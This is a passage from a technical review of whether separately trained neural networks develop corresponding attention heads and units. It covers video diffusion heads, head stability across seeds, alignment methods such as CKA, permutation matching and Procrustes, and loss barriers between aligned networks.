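The clearest separation of a head's layer from its number within that layer comes from video diffusion models. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained nine models that generate short videos, with three seeds at each of three sizes (306 million, 760 million and 1.03 billion weights). Each layer, or *block*, has spatial heads, which connect positions within one frame, and temporal heads, which connect the same position across the 16 frames of a clip.

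Ha and colleagues measured how concentrated each temporal head's attention was. Their score is 1 − H/log 16, where H is the entropy of the head's weights over the 16 frames, averaged over many examples. A head scores 0 if it spreads its weight evenly over all 16 frames, 0.5 if it spreads it evenly over 4, and 1 if it puts all its weight on one. They selected the heads whose score rose by more than 0.1 during training and passed a statistical test for a change in trend.

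In the two main 760M runs, this rule selected 16 and 23 of the 448 temporal heads. Averaging over all heads hides them. In run A, the mean score of all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while the mean of the 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488.

Five heads had the same block and number in both runs. If all 448 heads were interchangeable, the chance-overlap formula would give 16 × 23 / 448 = 0.82 expected matches, and five or more would occur only about once in 1,500 comparisons. This is not strong evidence that particular heads attract particular functions, because all five matches are in the first block and heads in different blocks are not interchangeable.

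| | 760M, runs A and B | 1.03B, runs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal heads in the model | 448 | 588 |
| Selected heads in each run | 16 and 23 | 75 and 26 |
| Shared heads | 5 | 9 |
| Expected by chance, all heads interchangeable | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Selected in the first block | 8 and 8 of 16 | 10 and 12 of 21 |
| Shared in the first block | 5 | 6 |
| Expected by chance in the first block | 4 | 5.7 |
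| Shared in all other blocks | 0 | 3 |
| Expected by chance in all other blocks | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Each 760M run selected half of the first block's 16 heads, so chance would produce 8 × 8 / 16 = 4 matches there on average, and five or more in 31 per cent of comparisons. The 1.03B runs follow the same pattern. Their three matches outside the first block are also consistent with chance, which would produce at least three about one time in five.

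Ha and colleagues confirmed the importance of the first block by testing whether same-size runs agreed on which heads gained the most concentration, after adjusting for each head's state at step 1,000. All nine pairs of runs agreed far more than chance predicts. When the researchers excluded the first block, no pair met the same threshold.

Permutation symmetry predicts the chance-level overlap within the block. It also allows, but doesn't require, the first block to play a special role in every run. The split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M shows that a function's layer can vary. Ha and colleagues do not know why the first block is favoured, and say that finding out would take experiments that alter the training or the order of the blocks.

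Even heads with the same number in both runs can have different functions. Head 15 of the first block is one of the five matches in the 760M models, but at the end of training it gave 55 per cent of its attention weight to the next frame in run A and 43 per cent to the previous frame in run B. The types of attention pattern were more reproducible than the heads that had them. Both runs contained heads in which each frame attends mostly to itself, to the previous frame or to the next frame.

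These are patterns of attention, and it is unclear how much they affect the videos. When Ha and colleagues switched off ten of the selected heads in run A, a measure of inconsistency between frames did not rise, and switching off ten random heads gave an indistinguishable result. They note that the measure also falls whenever the video has less motion, as it did in both cases, so the test cannot show whether these heads play a role.

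### When the video heads appear

The timing of the temporal heads in the video models was much less orderly than that of the previous-token heads. In each of the main 760M runs, the onsets of the selected heads ranged from about step 2,000 to past step 60,000, rather than falling in a single period.

Ha and colleagues also compared the onsets of temporal and spatial heads, using a slightly looser selection rule. Theirs is one of the few studies to test both order and position on the same runs. The table gives the median onset, estimated from where each head's trajectory bends.

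| Run | Temporal heads, median onset | Spatial heads, median onset | Earlier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 10,000 | 18,000 | temporal |
| 760M, run B | 10,000 | 25,000 | temporal |
| 1.03B, run A | 10,183 | 14,185 | temporal |
| 1.03B, run B | 9,529 | 4,910 | spatial |

With 760 million weights, the temporal and spatial heads specialised in the same order under both seeds, but with 1.03 billion weights, the order depended on the seed. A second way of estimating the onsets gives the same result for each of the four runs. The temporal heads specialised at nearly the same time in the two larger runs, so the reversal comes from the spatial heads, which specialised almost three times as early in run B as in the other.

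This is a real but limited exception to a reproducible order. Temporal and spatial specialisation are broad groups of heads with widely spread onsets, not two well-defined functions, and a group's median onset can move when the selection rule picks different heads. The rule picked 92 spatial heads in run A and 152 in run B. The exception is also consistent with the theory, since nothing suggests that the two groups differ enough in strength to fix their order.

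### Heads without an exact counterpart

If two runs differed only in the numbering of their heads, every head in one run would have a perfect match in the same layer of the other. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how close trained language models come to this, using more than 1,200 GPT-style models. They trained 24 small configurations 50 times each, combining 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without neuron layers between the attention layers, and with either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. They also trained two versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, 5 times each.

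Their measure of *stability* works as follows:

1. Run a head from one model and a head from the same layer of another model on the same prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity between their attention patterns.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other models.

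The third step searches the whole layer, so the result does not depend on how either model numbers its heads. A result below 1 therefore reflects a difference that renumbering the heads cannot remove.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in the other model, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but matches from neighbouring layers were more common in the middle layers. Layers therefore correspond across seeds more reliably near the input than in the middle of a network. This is consistent with both the recurring first block in the video models and the varying layer in Pythia-14M.

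Unrelated attention patterns can also have a high cosine similarity, so the value of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the heads recur. For example, a pure previous-token head and a head that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far have a similarity of 0.68 on a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 on one of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may instead reflect the lower similarity between unrelated patterns on longer prompts.

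High stability can also come from repetition within a layer, because several heads may match the same head in the other run. If run A has four previous-token heads and run B has one, all four match it closely. Bali and colleagues report that heads resemble each other most in the early and late layers and are most distinct in the middle layers. Part of the difference in stability between layers may therefore arise because a distinctive head has fewer potential matches.

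AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also made heads clearly more stable across runs than Adam did in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without neuron layers. Prediction error hardly changed. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which fits the idea that unchecked weight growth makes runs differ, but a correlation between layers can't prove it. The numbering of the heads is random with either optimiser, so the choice of optimiser affects only how similar the sets of heads are across runs.

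Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity measure for the stream, one that rotations do not change, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The result still suggests how runs with different heads can produce similar outputs, since the heads add their outputs to the same stream and different individual outputs can give a similar sum. All these measurements come from trained models, so they cannot show whether matching heads appeared at the same time.

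### Heads that lose or take over a role

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the assignment of functions to heads can change during a training run. The study tracked Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of text to identify the heads behind several simple tasks. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This relies partly on *name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name and copy it. Another task relies on *successor heads*, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

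In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens (2,000 steps) and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion tokens (near step 14,000). Head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training but lost this behaviour towards the end, just as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method for solving the name task changed along with the heads. In the method they had worked out from the final checkpoint, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name-movers copy the remaining one. Another group lowers the probability of the repeated name. To test each step, the researchers replaced the output of the relevant heads with their output on an altered prompt. They then did the same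 for all the heads that could have contributed to that step and compared the damage.

The share of the effect due to the expected heads was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer. These shares changed little after the mechanism had formed, in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The mechanism differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the 160M model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repetition.

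This result compares checkpoints and model sizes, not seeds. It shows that a function can persist after the head performing it stops doing so, but not that a model trained from another seed would use the same method or that the same roles would move between its heads. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of methods.

Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads begin to appear near 2 billion tokens across model sizes. In the previous-token experiment, another type of head also began to appear near that point across seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports a similar handover in the main Pythia-14M run, where switching off head 3.1 did the most damage early in training and switching off head 3.2 did the most damage later. However, Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers often lack a close counterpart in another seed. Attention patterns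 alone cannot show whether the seeds still use the same overall method in those layers.

Handovers between heads affect how an experimenter should measure both claims. Two runs may use the same head for a function at step 10,000 but not at step 100,000, so any overlap applies only to the checkpoints compared. To find when a function first appears, an experimenter must use a score taken over all the heads, such as the maximum or the sum. For example, head 11.0 in Pythia-160m becomes a strong successor head only late in training, but another head performed the function from early in the run. An experimenter who identified head 11.0 at the last checkpoint and traced only that head backwards would conclude that the function appeared much later than it did.

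## How can runs be compared when their units do not correspond?

Runs can be compared without pairing their units by taking the maximum score over all heads. Other methods compare more internal detail but assume more about how the units of two runs are related. A small example shows what each method detects. The table lists two units' responses to three inputs, after subtracting each unit's average. Runs B to E are variations on run A.

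| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Relation to run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | |
| B | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | Units swapped |
| C | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | Rotated by 45 degrees |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | Both units respond with the average of A's two units |
| E | (10, 0, −10) | (0, 1, −1) | Unit 1 responds ten times as strongly |

### Comparing outputs

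Suppose that the next layer of run A adds twice unit 1 to unit 2, which gives the outputs (2, 1, −3). Runs B, C and E can produce the same outputs with suitable outgoing weights, for example (0.2, 1) in run E. Run D's units respond identically to inputs 1 and 2, so the closest it can get is (1.5, 1.5, −3). Comparing outputs therefore separates run D from the others, but does not separate A, B, C and E from one another.

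The simplest output measure is the share of test questions on which two runs give the same answer. High accuracy inflates this share, because two runs that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on at least 80 per cent of questions even if they never make the same mistake. Cohen's κ partly corrects for this. One can also compare the probabilities that the runs assign to all the possible answers. McCann did this for small transformers that check nested brackets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

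For the learning order, the outputs have to supply an onset for each function. *Kendall's τ* then compares two runs by looking at every pair of functions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

In the earlier example with five functions, only C and D changed places between the runs. Nine of the ten pairs kept their order, so Kendall's τ is 0.8, slightly below the Spearman correlation of 0.9. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that keep their order, here 90 per cent. Working with pairs also makes it easy to leave out any pair in which one function is a prerequisite for the other, and to count two functions as tied when their onsets fall between the same checkpoints.

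### Comparing similarities between inputs

The next method looks inside the network but avoids units altogether. Let X be the table of responses in one run, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The table XXᵀ then contains the product of the responses to every pair of inputs, summed over units. For run A it is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
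| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Rotating the internal space by R turns X into XR, so the table becomes XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The rotation cancels, so run C has the same table as run A. Run B does too, because a permutation is a rotation in the sense defined earlier.

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two such tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks and gave an equivalent formula:

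CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and each column of X and Y has an average of zero. The score lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if one network's responses are all multiplied by the same number. Runs A and B score 1, and so do runs A and C.

To test whether CKA can be used to match layers across runs, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer in the same position 99.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 45.4 per cent with linear regression and at most 15.1 per cent with versions of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any invertible linear change of coordinates. CKA's advantage was smaller for transformers, where all the measures worked to some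 extent.

CKA can't distinguish run A from run B, so it doesn't show which unit does what. It also gives the most weight to the directions in which responses vary most. Run D responds identically to inputs 1 and 2, yet its CKA with run A is 9/(3 × 3.16) = 0.95, because the difference between those inputs lies along a direction that accounts for only a quarter of the variance in run A.

The score also applies only to the inputs the experimenter chose, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. On inputs 1 and 3 alone, runs A and D have a CKA of exactly 1.

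### Matching units one to one

To find out which unit of one run corresponds to which unit of another, an experimenter can search for the best permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues describe a version that uses the units' activity:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's responses.
2. In each layer, calculate the similarity between every unit of run A and every unit of run B.
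3. Choose one entry from each row and each column of this table so that their sum is as large as possible.
4. Reorder the units of run B accordingly, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.

The third step is to solve a *linear assignment problem* for each layer separately. Trying all 512! permutations of a 512-unit layer is impossible, but standard algorithms find the best one in time that grows with the cube of the layer's width.

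In the example, units with the same label in runs A and B have a correlation of only 0.5. The full table is

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, unit 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Keeping the labels gives correlations that sum to 1 and swapping them gives a sum of 2, so the algorithm swaps the units and both correlations rise to 1. In run C, the best pairing gives a correlation of 0.5 for unit 1 and 0.87 for unit 2, because each of C's units is a mixture of A's two units.

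Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared one-to-one matching with *semi-matching* in *Convergent Learning* (2015). Semi-matching pairs each unit of run A with the most similar unit in run B, even if that unit is already paired with another. With run C, it would pair both of A's units with unit 2, each with a correlation of 0.87. Bali and colleagues' stability measure for attention heads is also a semi-matching. Li and colleagues suggest that the two procedures differ most when networks use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one run has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends one-to-one matching to layers with different numbers of units.

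The second version of one-to-one matching compares weights, so it needs no inputs. Two units with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights probably do the same thing. In the example, the outgoing weights are (2, 1) in run A and (1, 2) in run B. Multiplying the weights of paired units and adding the products gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for equal labels and 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 for swapped labels. The higher total is the better match, so this method also pairs the units with swapped labels.

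Deeper networks are harder, because the incoming weights of a unit in layer 3 are listed in the order of the units in layer 2, which is itself arbitrary. The layers therefore can't be solved separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no fast exact method is known. Their approximate method is:

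1. Start with the units of run B in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random. Keeping the order in all other layers fixed, add up the similarity of incoming and outgoing weights for every pair of units, and solve the assignment problem for that layer.
3. Continue with the other layers, and repeat until no layer changes.

This method takes seconds to a few minutes and always stops, though not necessarily at the best answer. Because it ignores the data, it counts a large weight on an input that almost never occurs as much as an equally large weight on a common one.

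Some units may correspond only as a group. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, say that two sets of units, one from each run, match if linear combinations of the units in either set can reproduce each unit in the other up to a chosen error. Their algorithm finds the largest match by starting with both complete layers and removing units that the other side can't reproduce, until each remaining unit can be reproduced. In the example, each unit of run A matches one unit of run B, but runs A and C match only as two complete pairs.

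### Finding the best rotation

When a layer has no preferred axes, as in the residual stream, the search can cover all rotations instead of only permutations. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, and unlike weight matching it has an exact solution. For response tables X and Z, again with column averages of zero:

1. Calculate M = ZᵀX.
2. Write M as UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition.
3. Set R = UVᵀ and replace Z by ZR.

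This R makes ‖X − ZR‖² as small as possible. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Z‖² minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of RᵀM, and a rotation can't change the first two terms. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of ΣVᵀRᵀU. The matrix VᵀRᵀU is a rotation, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when it is the identity. This happens when R = UVᵀ. The largest sum is the total of the singular values, so the similarity after alignment is

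(sum of the singular values of M) / (‖X‖ ‖Z‖).

For runs A and C, the singular values are 3 and 1 and both tables have length 2, so the score is (3 + 1)/(2 × 2) = 1. The rotation also shows how to recover run A's units from run C's. For example, 0.71 times C's unit 1 plus 0.71 times C's unit 2 gives (1, 0, −1), which is A's unit 1. CKA does not give this mapping, but *Contravariance Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes score.

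### Which method suits which part of the network

| Comparison with run A | B (swapped) | C (rotated) | D (merged) | E (unit 1 × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of same-label units | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.87 | 1, 1 |
| Best one-to-one match | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.87 | 1, 1 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Can produce A's outputs | yes | yes | no | yes |

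One-to-one matching by correlation suits ReLU neurons, whose symmetries are reordering and positive rescaling, and it gives runs B and E a perfect score. CKA and Procrustes score run E below run D, even though E computes the same function as A and D can't. They can also overrate the similarity of neurons, because they ignore rotation, which is not one of the neurons' symmetries. Procrustes or CKA is the better choice for the residual stream, because one-to-one matching underrates run C, which differs from A only in its choice of axes.

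The more freedom an alignment has, the more easily it makes unrelated networks look alike. Linear regression allows any linear map. Each unit's responses to the three inputs sum to zero, so they have only two degrees of freedom, and any two units that aren't proportional to each other can be combined to reproduce any other unit's responses. A regression would therefore find a perfect fit between run A and almost any other two-unit network. More generally, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between networks that have at least as many units as inputs, provided that their responses are linearly independent. Regression also gives different results in the two directions. Run A's units predict run D's perfectly, but run D's units explain only 75 per cent of the variance in run A's.

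Convolutional layers need a restricted alignment because only their channels are interchangeable. Using stacked images of digits, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) showed in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that aligning with a rotation over all channels and positions together makes scrambled images equivalent to intact ones, while rotating only the channels keeps them distinct.

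### Comparing checkpoints

Each of these methods compares two networks at one point in training. To compare two training histories, the experimenter also has to decide which checkpoints to pair, and whether to align the units once or repeatedly.

Pairing checkpoints by step ensures that both runs have seen the same amount of data and are at the same point in the learning-rate schedule, but one run may learn more slowly. In the example with five functions, run 1 acquired C at step 4,000 and run 2 at step 9,000. At step 6,000, their internal structures would differ mostly because run 2 is slower.

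Checkpoints from two runs can be paired by milestone. The experimenter chooses an event that both runs reach, such as the onset of a particular function, and compares the checkpoints at which each run reaches it. Checkpoints between two milestones can be paired by relative position, so the checkpoint halfway between two onsets in one run is paired with the halfway checkpoint in the other. Milestones should be measured from the network's outputs or from a score over all units. A loss value is a weaker milestone than the onset of a function, because two runs can reach the same loss with different functions.

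Pairing checkpoints by milestone removes differences in timing, so it can't show whether two runs develop at the same speed. If the learning rate depends on the step, the paired checkpoints may also have been trained at different learning rates. It therefore helps to report pairings by both step and milestone, or to calculate CKA between every checkpoint of one run and every checkpoint of the other. If the second run is slower but otherwise similar, each checkpoint of the first will most resemble a later checkpoint of the second.

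Whether to use one alignment for all checkpoints or a separate one for each depends on the question. Fitting a single permutation at the end of training and applying it to earlier checkpoints can show whether units that correspond at the end already corresponded earlier. But if a function moves from one head to another in only one of the runs, this permutation will pair the wrong heads at checkpoints before the move, and the runs will look less similar than they are.

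Aligning two runs separately at each checkpoint gives the best pairing at that checkpoint, but neuron 17 in one run may be paired with a different neuron in the other run each time. A curve of "neuron 17's partner" over training would then combine the histories of different neurons. Counting how many pairs stay the same between checkpoints can reveal this problem. If the pairs were random, a layer of 512 units would keep one pair on average.

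Weight matching can also fail on early checkpoints. In image classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that it could not align two runs at checkpoints before about epoch 80. The method relies on large weights, which appear later in training, and it starts working earlier in training for layers near the input than for later layers. A permutation fitted at the end of training did align the early checkpoints, so the runs already corresponded but weight matching had failed to detect it. Activation matching was generally more robust.

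Rotations can also drift within a single run. McCann fitted the best rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, in the middle of the network. Its distance from the identity matrix was 16.8, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between each axis and its rotated version. A random rotation of the same size would be at a distance of about 32. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features, was trained on one checkpoint's activity and then applied to the other's. It reconstructed the new activity worse than a constant guess would, but after the rotation it explained 73 per cent of the variance. A single rotation used for a whole run can therefore be inaccurate at its far end.

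Averaging "neuron 17" across seeds isn't meaningful, whichever checkpoints are chosen. Averaging runs A and B gives units 1 and 2 the same response, (0.5, 0.5, −1). These are the responses in run D, which can't distinguish inputs 1 and 2, although A and B both can. With many seeds, the average for neuron 17 approaches the average for the whole layer, because each label is equally likely to carry each function. Averages across seeds are informative only for quantities that don't depend on labels, such as the highest score in a layer, or for units that the experimenter has first aligned to a common reference run.

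### Safeguards

An alignment is a fitted model, so some of its apparent success comes from fitting the particular inputs used. A rotation of 512 dimensions, for example, has 130,816 adjustable parameters. The table gives approximate scores for two unrelated 512-unit layers whose responses are independent Gaussian noise.

| Measure | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best partner | 0.03 | 0.01 |
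| Procrustes | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With only 1,000 inputs, the CKA of the unrelated layers is about 0.34. For d units and n inputs, it is roughly d/(n + d). This is a bias in the estimate, since CKA fits no alignment, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased version among the common variants. Williams and colleagues confirmed on convolutional networks that measures with more flexible alignments need more inputs before their values stabilize.

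For permutations and rotations, the remedy is to fit the alignment on one set of inputs and score it on another. The Procrustes score for noise then averages 0. The two sets should contain different documents or images. Neighbouring tokens in one text produce similar activity, so splitting a text between the sets would leak information from one to the other.

Real activity isn't Gaussian noise, so a score also needs a baseline from networks. Different baselines rule out different explanations:

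- Shuffling the inputs separately in each network, as Williams and colleagues did, preserves the statistics of each network's activity but destroys any relation between the two. A score that survives shuffling doesn't reflect a shared response to the inputs.
- Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the data alone. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained image classifiers resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.
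- Random rotations show whether a fitted rotation has any special structure. McCann's rotations between seeds were about 7 per cent closer to their nearest permutation than to the identity. This might suggest that the runs partly share axes, but searching all permutations brings a random rotation just as close.

The last safeguard is to report the spread between seeds. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but these aren't independent measurements because each run appears in nine of them. A single failed run would distort a fifth of the pairs. Kornblith and colleagues calculated their standard errors with the *jackknife*, leaving out one run at a time, recalculating the average and measuring how much it changed.

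When more than two runs are compared, the alignments between pairs may also be inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues aligned networks A and B to a third network, C, and found that A and B then matched each other much less well than when aligned directly. The choice of reference run can therefore affect the result, and repeating the analysis with another reference shows how much.

Two runs can each be very similar to a third run but much less similar to each other. Williams and colleagues recommend converting a Procrustes score into an angle, because angles obey the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart the two runs can be. If A and B each score 0.9 against C, each angle is about 26 degrees, so A and B are at most 52 degrees apart and their score could be as low as 0.62. High similarity to one reference run is therefore weak evidence that all the seeds resemble each other, and the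 scores of individual pairs are worth reporting alongside the average.

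## Do two runs become the same network once aligned?

Matching the units of two runs gives a score for each pair of units, but it doesn't show whether the whole networks are the same. The strongest claim would be that the runs differ only by a symmetry, so that renumbering the units of one would turn it into the other. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because two seeds start from weights that aren't relabellings of each other. A more practical test is whether the aligned networks lie in the same valley of the loss.

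### The loss barrier

Let A and B be the weights of two trained networks with the same architecture. The *loss barrier* measures how far the loss rises along the straight line between them, compared with the losses at the two ends:

max over α from 0 to 1 of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B).

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are *linearly connected*. The two-unit network for 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) shows why alignment matters. Runs A and B compute the same function with their units swapped. Halfway between them, both units have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 1.5. This network outputs 1.5 for both (1, 0), where the target is 2, and (0, 1), where the target is 1. Half the squared error is 0.125 for each input, compared with zero for runs A and B, so the barrier is 0.125. Swapping run B's units first removes the barrier because the two sets of weights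 become identical.

A barrier of zero doesn't mean two networks are identical. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that connected networks still differ somewhat in their internal responses, probably because they can disagree on individual examples. A high barrier isn't conclusive either, because the search may have missed a better permutation.

### Early success with wide image classifiers

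Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and with different batch orders, aligned them and measured the barrier. They aligned the networks by matching weights, by matching activity, or by searching directly for a permutation that lowers the loss of the halfway network. The direct search worked best but took far more computation.

| Data and network | Barrier after alignment |
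|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | Zero with all three methods |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 of standard width | Clearly above zero |
| CIFAR-10, much wider ResNet-20 | Zero |
| ImageNet | 67 per cent lower than without alignment, but not zero |

For the digits, the halfway network had a lower test loss than either trained network. The ResNet-20 result was the first zero barrier between two independently trained networks of that type. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would also close the gap on ImageNet.

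The dependence on width fits the theory of the learning order, in which sums and maxima over many units vary less between seeds in wider layers. But the narrow networks had similar training dynamics without being connected, so similar loss curves are not evidence that two runs have become the same network with its units relabeled.

Whether alignment succeeds also depends on how the networks were trained. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation can connect, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that two solutions can be connected. Gradient descent seems to favour solutions that can be, but they leave open why.

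In another experiment, two networks learned from different parts of CIFAR-100, one mostly from the first 50 classes and the other mostly from the last 50. After alignment, averaging their weights gave a network with lower test loss on the full set of classes than either original, though not higher accuracy. Alignment can therefore make it useful to average two networks' weights even when the networks still differ.

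### One permutation for a whole training run

Sharma and colleagues extended the test from finished networks to checkpoints throughout training. They trained two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and batches. They fitted one permutation of the second network's units at the end of training and applied it to all of that network's earlier checkpoints. Before alignment, the barrier in classification error between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points. After alignment, it was between 3 and 8 points at every checkpoint.

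The earliest checkpoints provide the weakest evidence. An untrained classifier with ten classes gets about 90 per cent of images wrong, and so does almost any mixture of two such classifiers, so the barrier is low whichever permutation one uses. A low barrier is more informative once both networks classify well.

It suggests that neurons that correspond at the end of training already corresponded at those later checkpoints. A neuron's function could still have changed during that time if its partner's changed in the same way. Some neurons could also have changed partners, since the remaining barrier is not zero.

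To find out when the correspondence settles, Sharma and colleagues copied each run at various points and trained the copies to the end with new batch orders. When the copies were made after about epoch 5, two copies of the same run ended up linearly connected, and the permutation fitted to the original runs also aligned the copies of run A with the copies of run B. After that epoch, therefore, the batch order could no longer change which neurons corresponded, at least not by enough to raise the barrier much.

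They also tested whether the same connections matter in both runs. A method called *iterative magnitude pruning* trains a network, removes the smallest 20 per cent of its weights, resets the rest to their values from earlier in training, and repeats. The result is a *mask*, a list of the connections to keep. With a mask from run A, run B trained to full accuracy using about 7 per cent of its weights, provided the researchers first aligned run B with run A. Without alignment, the mask failed at every level of pruning. The matched neurons therefore share the connections that a small network needs to learn the task, which a low barrier alone wouldn't show.

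### Why a permutation found at the start did not work

A permutation fitted to the two sets of starting weights did not lower the barrier after training. Earlier work had found that such a permutation could lower the barrier in small fully connected networks, but Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce this in their larger ones.

The race between units in the toy model suggests one reason. A unit's future function depends on its small initial overlap with the directions that matter for the task, but weight matching compares the full incoming weight vectors, which lie mostly outside those directions. For a neuron with 500 incoming weights, one useful direction accounts for about 1/500 of the squared length of the starting weight vector. The best match at the start therefore depends mostly on random components unrelated to the task.

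The batches may also affect the final correspondence. If different batches in the first few epochs can still change which valley a run ends in, the starting weights don't determine that correspondence, and even a better matching method couldn't fully recover it from those weights alone.

### Two runs are easier to connect than three

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two claims that earlier work had often confused:

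- *Weak connectivity* means that for every pair of runs, some permutation connects them. The permutation for run A can be different for each partner.
- *Strong connectivity* means that each run has one permutation that works for all partners. After this single relabelling, every pair is connected.

The same permutation of units aligns two runs at all their matching checkpoints, but a third run may need a different one.

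Strong connectivity is closer to the idea that all runs are relabelled versions of one network. Weak connectivity doesn't guarantee strong connectivity, because two networks can each be connected to a third without being connected to each other. For example, if run C sits at the bend of a curved valley and runs A and B sit at the two ends, the straight lines from C to A and from C to B can stay inside the valley while the line from A to B crosses a ridge.

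When Sharma and colleagues aligned A and B to a third network, the remaining barrier between them fell as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became wider. They therefore conjectured that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks. The matching methods may cause part of that barrier, but for networks of ordinary width there is evidence only for weak connectivity.

### A single changed weight

If networks trained from different seeds differed only in the order of their units, two runs with the same starting weights and batches should end up almost identical even if one is slightly disturbed. Kwok and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by copying a network during training, changing one copy slightly, and training both on identical batches with no other randomness.

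At the start of training, changes of 0.01 per cent of the scale of the starting weights led to large barriers, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10 per cent produced a barrier. In the copying experiment on VGG-16, the sensitive period also came early in training.

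Aligning the disturbed copy with the original did not reduce the barrier. The two networks' internal responses, measured with an angle based on CKA, also differed more when the disturbance was earlier or larger. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the disturbance changes the network's function and doesn't merely exchange neurons.

This is a reasonable interpretation, though weight matching is a weak test of it. Weight matching had also failed to remove the barrier between independent ResNet-20s of standard width, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might succeed. They argue that this is unlikely, because weight matching usually lowers the barrier between independent runs at least somewhat, but it didn't lower the barrier between these two copies at all. The copies also start with the same neurons in the same places, so relabelling was never the most likely difference between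 them. A wider and shallower network, trained with a slower initial rise in the learning rate, was more stable but not completely stable.

The experiment shows that two runs can reach different valleys without showing that they learn functions in different orders.

### Few neurons have a counterpart

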